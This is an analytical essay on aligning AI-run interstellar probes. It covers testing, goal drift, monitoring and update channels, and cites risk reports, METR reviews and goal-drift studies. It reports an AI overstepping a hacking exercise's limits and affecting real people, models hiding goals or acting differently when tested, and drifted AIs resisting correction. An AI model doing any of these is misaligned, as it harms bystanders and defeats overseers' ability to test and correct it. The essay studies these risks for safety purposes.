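Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour in general and that nobody has noticed. It gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes that researchers deliberately designed to cause trouble, the way the company trained these particular models, and the results of behavioural tests. The report rates hidden misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each ground, but "very unlikely" overall.

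Combining several checks works well if they fail for different reasons. Four independent checks that each miss 30% of bad goals would together miss only 0.8%. But if a model hid its goals, the same deception might defeat several checks, and the combined miss rate could be close to 30%. Extra copies of a probe's data have the same weakness when a single fault can damage them all.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to the safeguards or to training in good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident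 that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

The main reason for reassurance is that a model with the wrong goals may still be safe if it cannot do much damage. That would not apply to a self-replicating probe, which has to be able to build an industry from rock and launch more probes. Anthropic's argument also relies on monitoring and on being able to limit the harm if something goes wrong. A probe's makers would lose most of that protection once it had left for another star.

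METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had raised related concerns about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found several steps of the argument weak. METR was confident partly because people had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. In a summary of the review, METR (2026) explained that it mainly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the tests were sensitive enough, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave differently. Anthropic's August report lists the same problem among its limitations.

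It would be especially hard to test how a probe's AI behaves without supervision. The makers would have to convince it that it had reached another star and that nobody could switch it off, and a capable AI might notice small flaws in the simulation. A few weeks of good behaviour in the Solar System would also be weak evidence of what it would do after a thousand years alone.

Tests can still reveal serious problems, sometimes ones that nobody was looking for. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute asked another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network in a hacking exercise. The institute had left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of the 43 runs and affected real people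 and organisations.

A problem that appears in one run out of five is easy to find. If all 43 runs had gone well, the institute could have been 95% confident only that the failure rate in this kind of exercise was below about 7%. A lineage of 10¹¹ probes needs a much lower rate. If each probe faced one comparable choice and had a one-in-a-million chance of committing a violation, about 100,000 probes would commit one.

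The value of a year of checking depends on how good the test is. Suppose a design has a 60% chance of having the right goals, and every good design passes the test. A pass raises that chance to only 65% if 80% of bad designs also pass, but to 94% if only 10% do. On Ord's figures, even the weaker test would justify a delay of about 400 million years if there were no rival. But if a rival were ready to take half of everything, and that half had no value to the makers, neither test would be worth a year's delay.

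Repeating the weaker test for another year might teach the makers almost nothing, because a design that hid its goals once could do so again. They would do better to spend the year developing a test that fewer bad designs can pass.

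## Whether goals stay fixed or can be corrected after launch

Even if the careful power's tests work and its seed probe leaves with the right goals, those goals may change after launch. Redundant storage can keep the original AI intact for a billion years, but the AI that runs the factory has to learn about a new star system, so it can't stay identical to the original. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden and colleagues concede that error correction guarantees only that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly. It doesn't prevent a change in goals that comes from a program running exactly as designed.

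### How learning can change a goal

If an AI keeps its goals in a separate file, it can learn anything without altering the file, and redundancy protects the file from damage. People's values, however, seem to be spread over many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and new experiences can change any of these. Finnveden and colleagues think an AI might be similar. Today's neural networks have no separate file for their goals, and training one in a new skill alters many of the same numbers that produce its other behaviour.

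Even storing the goals in a separate file would not keep their meaning fixed, because goals refer to things in the world, and an AI may revise its ideas about what the world contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and it can no longer tell which states satisfy the goal.

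De Blanc suggests translating the goal by finding the closest match between the old model and the new one. In a small test, an agent that wanted to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor believed the corridor had four positions and then learned that it had five. The best match after ten runs paired the old right-hand end with the new one, as most people would expect. But the third of the five positions matched the old second and third about equally well, so an agent that wanted to stand in the second position would have given the new third position about half the value. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it needs too much computation for large models. The search also found several different solutions from random starting points, so two probes could translate the same goal differently.

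This problem could affect the rule about inhabited worlds. Suppose the makers define an inhabited world as one with cells that grow and divide, and a probe finds a cloud of chemicals that reproduces without cells. The stored rule is unchanged, but it now has two reasonable translations, one that protects the cloud and one that lets the probe mine it.

A probe can change its mind without value drift, since its makers may want it to learn that the cloud is alive. Finnveden and colleagues suggest three signs of drift. The new judgement may plainly contradict the original values. An unchanged copy of the AI, given an accurate summary, may object that the newer version has broken a rule the copy never wanted broken. Or the judgement may depend on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the AI heard the arguments.

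### Whether drift keeps growing

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a society of AIs cannot keep improving itself, stay completely isolated and remain as safe as it was at the start, all at the same time. In their model, each generation trains on a limited sample of the previous generation's output. The sample may not include safe responses to rare situations, and then nothing preserves the next generation's ability to give them. For example, if such responses make up one in 10,000 outputs, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of including none. They also prove that the system's information about human standards cannot increase from one generation to the next.

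A probe out of contact with home is isolated in this sense, because studying rocks teaches it nothing about what its makers value. But the proof does not show that a probe must lose information about those values. A probe that keeps an exact copy of its original AI keeps everything that AI knew about its makers' values, and can go back to it. The argument is therefore a serious warning for a lineage that trains a new AI in every generation, but a much weaker one for a lineage that keeps such a copy. Wang and colleagues also describe agents on Moltbook, a social network for AIs, that went along with one another's absurd or dangerous posts. These are selected cases with no comparison group, so they do not show that isolation caused this behavior.

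*Drift No More?* (2025) reports more hopeful results. In long conversations, language models drifted from the user's original instructions, but the drift levelled off, and reminders of the goal lowered the level at which it settled. As an illustration, suppose a system gains one unit of drift at each step but loses a tenth of what it already has. Its drift settles at 10 units. If reminders double the loss to a fifth, it settles at 5. However, a conversation is far shorter than a factory's working life, and even a stable amount of drift could be too much for an inhabited world.

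### Resets, supervisors and fresh copies

The simplest remedy is to restart the AI often from a tested version. Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”* describes an extreme form, a virtual environment of digital people that resets whenever anything important changes. Resets need no contact with home, so they work equally well at any distance. But building a probe can take a thousand years, so an AI that restarts every year has to read its predecessors' notes, and the notes may bring back the change that the restart removed.

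In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models would keep to a goal in a simulated investment task. They told the models to maximise profit while other messages pressed them to cut emissions instead. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted away from its goal, but newer ones kept to it almost perfectly for 30 steps. When the newer models took over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had already drifted, several adopted its drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the investment tests.

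In a harder version, most of the newer models identified the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell inherited shares that conflicted with it. A new copy of a probe's AI might state the right goal but leave its predecessor's mines running on an inhabited moon. Each investment test had only ten runs, and the effect depended heavily on the setting, so the results are of little use for estimating how often a well-designed probe would inherit goal drift.

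For work that needs a long memory, *AGI and Lock-In* proposes that less-changed copies supervise the more experienced ones. A supervisor only has to block catastrophic actions, not judge every action correctly. This also works without contact with home, but supervisors must know enough about the local system to tell a sensible adaptation from a fault, and the experiences that teach them this may change them too.

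Voting among several copies removes random drift in goals, just as it repairs random damage to data. But if something about the star system changes most of the copies in the same way, the changed version will win the vote.

For the most important decisions, a probe could start up its original AI and ask it for a ruling. MacAskill, in his essay for Forethought, compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The original has had no time to drift, but it needs a briefing, and the experienced AI that writes the briefing could slant it. So Finnveden and colleagues would brief several copies differently and have them compare conclusions.

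Finnveden and colleagues would prefer one central body to interpret a complicated goal where distance allows, because it could study each question thoroughly and every part of the institution would follow the same answer. A central body would be far too slow between stars, where a reply can take years or millennia, so every star system needs its own interpreters. These interpreters will face different puzzles and may reach different rulings. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that distant settlements carry a fixed procedure for settling such differences if they ever meet.

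A probe can also leave a doubtful case alone until an answer arrives. It loses little by leaving one moon unmined for 2,000 years if another has the same ore, but waiting does not work if a rival is about to arrive. A more fearful institution could ban troubling arguments or stop philosophical inquiry altogether. That would also protect any error in the original seed, because the probe could never discover it by reasoning.

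Finnveden and colleagues know of no credible objection to complete stability, but cannot rule out every source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift from within. They also think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens, and even on a cautious reading they put the chance at 20% or more. Karnofsky finds such stability plausible but is far from confident in the argument. All these estimates are for a society that invests heavily in stability, which a power rushing to launch a probe might not do.

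The remedies could also be cruel. Finnveden and colleagues say that frequent resets and some of the tests would raise severe ethical problems if used on human minds, and that AIs might matter morally too. Resetting one AI at each of 10¹¹ stars every year for a millennium would mean 10¹⁴ resets. It may be possible to design AIs that resets do not harm, but a power would have to establish this before launch, and a race would leave it little time to do so.

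### Launching early and deciding later

A power that can't settle its goals in time might launch anyway and send the goals later. Carl Shulman suggested that a probe could carry only a rule to obey orders sent out behind the frontier. MacAskill similarly imagines small spacecraft that build an industrial base at their destination, including an array of radio telescopes to receive further instructions.

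Armstrong and Sandberg describe "police probes" that a civilisation could send to other galaxies to guard them while leaving their resources unused. Even a civilisation with no use for those galaxies might fear that a breakaway group would flee there or that another civilisation would take them. If it waited to see which way the fugitives went, they might already be too far ahead to catch, so it could send probes everywhere first. The probes would stay out of sight and prevent unauthorised changes, perhaps indefinitely.

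A police probe that holds a star without using it still needs goals. From the day it lands, those goals must cover whom to stop, how much force to use, how much rock to turn into defences, and what to do if a native species builds its first rocket. Under the hasty power's faulty rule, life unlike Earth's would have no protection until better instructions arrived, and they could not restore a world the probe had already mined.

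In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes an agreement to delay settlement. This would keep the same options open without relying for thousands of years on machines that might misbehave. But every power would have to cooperate, whereas a single power could launch police probes.

### How long an order takes to catch up

Suppose a probe leaves at speed *v* and its makers send an order at the speed of light, *c*, *t* years later. After another *T* years, the order has travelled a distance *cT* and the probe *v*(*t* + *T*). The order catches up when these are equal:

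*cT* = *v*(*t* + *T*), so *T* = *vt* / (*c* − *v*)

If the probe flies at 99% of the speed of light and the order leaves after 100 years, *T* is 0.99 × 100 / 0.01 = 9,900 years. The probe is then 9,900 light-years from home, although only about 1,400 years have passed on board, because time runs slowly at that speed. The table shows how many years an order needs to catch a probe that keeps flying:

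| Probe speed (share of light speed) | Order sent after 1 year | Order sent after 100 years | Order sent after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 80% | 4 | 400 | 40,000 |
| 99% | 99 | 9,900 | 990,000 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 99,900 | 9,990,000 |

These long chases are less of a problem because an order can still reach a probe after it stops at its target. The order travels faster than the probe, so one sent 100 years after launch would arrive at most 100 years after the probe. At a star 1,000 light-years away, it would arrive 90 years after a probe that flew at 99% of the speed of light. The makers could give themselves a century to think by telling their probes to do nothing irreversible for the first 100 years after landing. Only the first probes would have to wait, since they could pass the order on to their offspring.

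The order may reach a distant target before the probe does. A probe that is inert in flight has no working receiver, so it would miss the signal as it passed. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, and a probe flying at 99% of the speed of light would get there 25,000 years after a signal that left at the same time. The makers would have to keep repeating the order for at least that long. For a galaxy a billion light-years away, that would be more than 10 million years.

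The makers could instead send the order on a faster probe. If the first probe flies at speed *v* and has a head start of *t*, a messenger flying at speed *w* catches it after a time of *vt* / (*w* − *v*). A messenger that leaves 100 years later at 99.9% of the speed of light catches a probe flying at 99% after 11,000 years, and could land beside it with a spare receiver. But if the makers could build such fast messengers from the start, they would probably have used that design for the first probes.

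The formulas assume that space is not expanding, which is accurate enough within the galaxy. Over billions of light-years, expansion gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it, which makes the probe easier to catch. But expansion also carries galaxies away, so an order sent too late never reaches them. For a probe launched at 99% of the speed of light, the makers have roughly two billion years before any galaxy it could settle moves beyond the reach of their signals.

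The makers will often get no reply to their orders, though. A signal can reach only half as far if a reply has to come back. A sphere with half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so probes in about seven-eighths of the region that humanity could affect might receive an order but could never report back. The makers would have to write those orders without learning what the probes had found or done.

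### An open or a closed channel

Engineers already repair distant spacecraft. When Voyager 1 stopped sending usable data, NASA (2024) traced the fault to a small portion of corrupted memory in one of the spacecraft's computers. NASA JPL's *Voyager Team Celebrates Engineering Data Return* describes the repair, which ended a five-month gap in the data. On 18 April 2024, the team sent commands to move some of the software to another part of the memory. The signal took 22.5 hours each way. Ten such exchanges take about 19 days with Voyager 1 but would take 120 years with a probe at Barnard's star.

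The same kind of channel could repair a seed error in a whole lineage. But whoever controls the channel can reprogram every probe that accepts updates through it. Digital signatures shut out anyone without the makers' keys, but a thief might steal the keys, or a later faction might lawfully inherit them and use them for goals the makers would have hated. Closing the channel prevents both kinds of misuse but makes any seed error permanent. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need, because centralised power may be exposed to attacks that a decentralised world would survive.

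The choice depends on three probabilities. Let *e* be the chance that the seed probe has the wrong goals, *r* the chance that the makers would notice and correct them in time, and *h* the chance that the wrong people take over an open channel and ruin the lineage. With a closed channel, the probes have the right goals with probability 1 − *e*. With an open one, the probability is (1 − *h*)(1 − *e* + *er*). The open channel is therefore better if:

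*h* < *er* / (1 − *e* + *er*)

Suppose the makers would correct 80% of wrong goals in time:

| Chance of wrong goals at launch | Highest acceptable chance of a takeover |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 40% | 35% |

An open channel for correcting probes after launch is most useful to a power that launched in a hurry and least useful to one that tested thoroughly. But a hurried power may also be careless with the keys that secure the channel, which would reduce this advantage.

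The risk of a takeover grows the longer the channel stays open. Based on the earlier figures for key theft, the chance is about one in 100,000 per century if three of five keys are required. That adds up to 0.25% over the 25,000 years needed for Andromeda and about 63% over 10 million years. These estimates don't include the added risk of a change of government at home.

The makers can use the speed of light to close the update channel. Suppose they decide before launch to stop sending updates after 400 years. A probe *L* light-years away then ignores any order that arrives more than 400 + *L* years after launch. If someone steals the keys at home in year 401, neither the keys nor a forged order can reach any probe before its deadline. This fails if someone far from home works out how to forge a signature without the keys. It also suits only nearby targets, because a probe flying at 99% of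 the speed of light to a star more than about 40,000 light-years away would land after its deadline.

The makers could also limit what an order may do. *AGI and Lock-In* suggests that an institution might resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A distant probe can't tell whether a vote at home was free, because it can check only the order's signature. But it could require one key for an order to pause and all five for an order to change its goals. Someone who stole a single key could then pause the expansion but not redirect it.

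In an online discussion of fast space settlement, one participant proposed that if the makers discovered a mistake, they could send the probes a convincing moral argument. A fresh copy of the original AI could judge the argument, so a thief who stole the keys would still need to persuade it. However, this corrects only the mistakes that the original AI can recognise. An AI that sees no value in life unlike Earth's may not be convinced by any argument for protecting such life.

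### Errors that would disable the channel

Engineers could repair Voyager 1 because the fault was in the computer that prepares data for transmission, and the spacecraft could still receive commands. Some errors in a probe would cut off the means of correcting them:

- **The receiver.** The plans for the antenna may be faulty, or a mistake in the star map may point it away from home.
- **The checking program.** With the wrong public key, the probe rejects every genuine order. A bug that makes it accept everything is worse, since anyone can then give it orders.
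- **The clock.** If the channel has a closing date, a fast clock makes the probe stop listening too soon.
- **The rule to obey.** The makers may have written it badly, or the AI may have drifted until it no longer wants to follow it.

Disobedience is the hardest of these to fix, because the AI has already received and understood the order. An AI whose goals have changed can predict that restoring the old ones would defeat its present plans, so it has a reason to ignore the order. Remedies for drift could make this worse. Menon and colleagues point out that agents that hold firmly to their goals may also resist correction.

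One experiment tested how well language models switch to a new goal. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the experimenters rewrote its original instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although a version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers did well. The experimenters didn't tell the models that the instructions had changed, so a clear announcement might work better. A probe might still be harder to redirect, because it may have pursued its old goal for a thousand years, with every note in its records supporting that goal.

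The makers can test the receiver, the checking program and the clock before launch by sending harmless orders. Obedience is harder to test, since an AI might follow every harmless order and refuse the first one that would change its goals. If a power has only a year for testing, it should spend much of that year on the channel and on the rules that prevent irreversible harm, because if those work, it has a chance to correct its other mistakes after launch.
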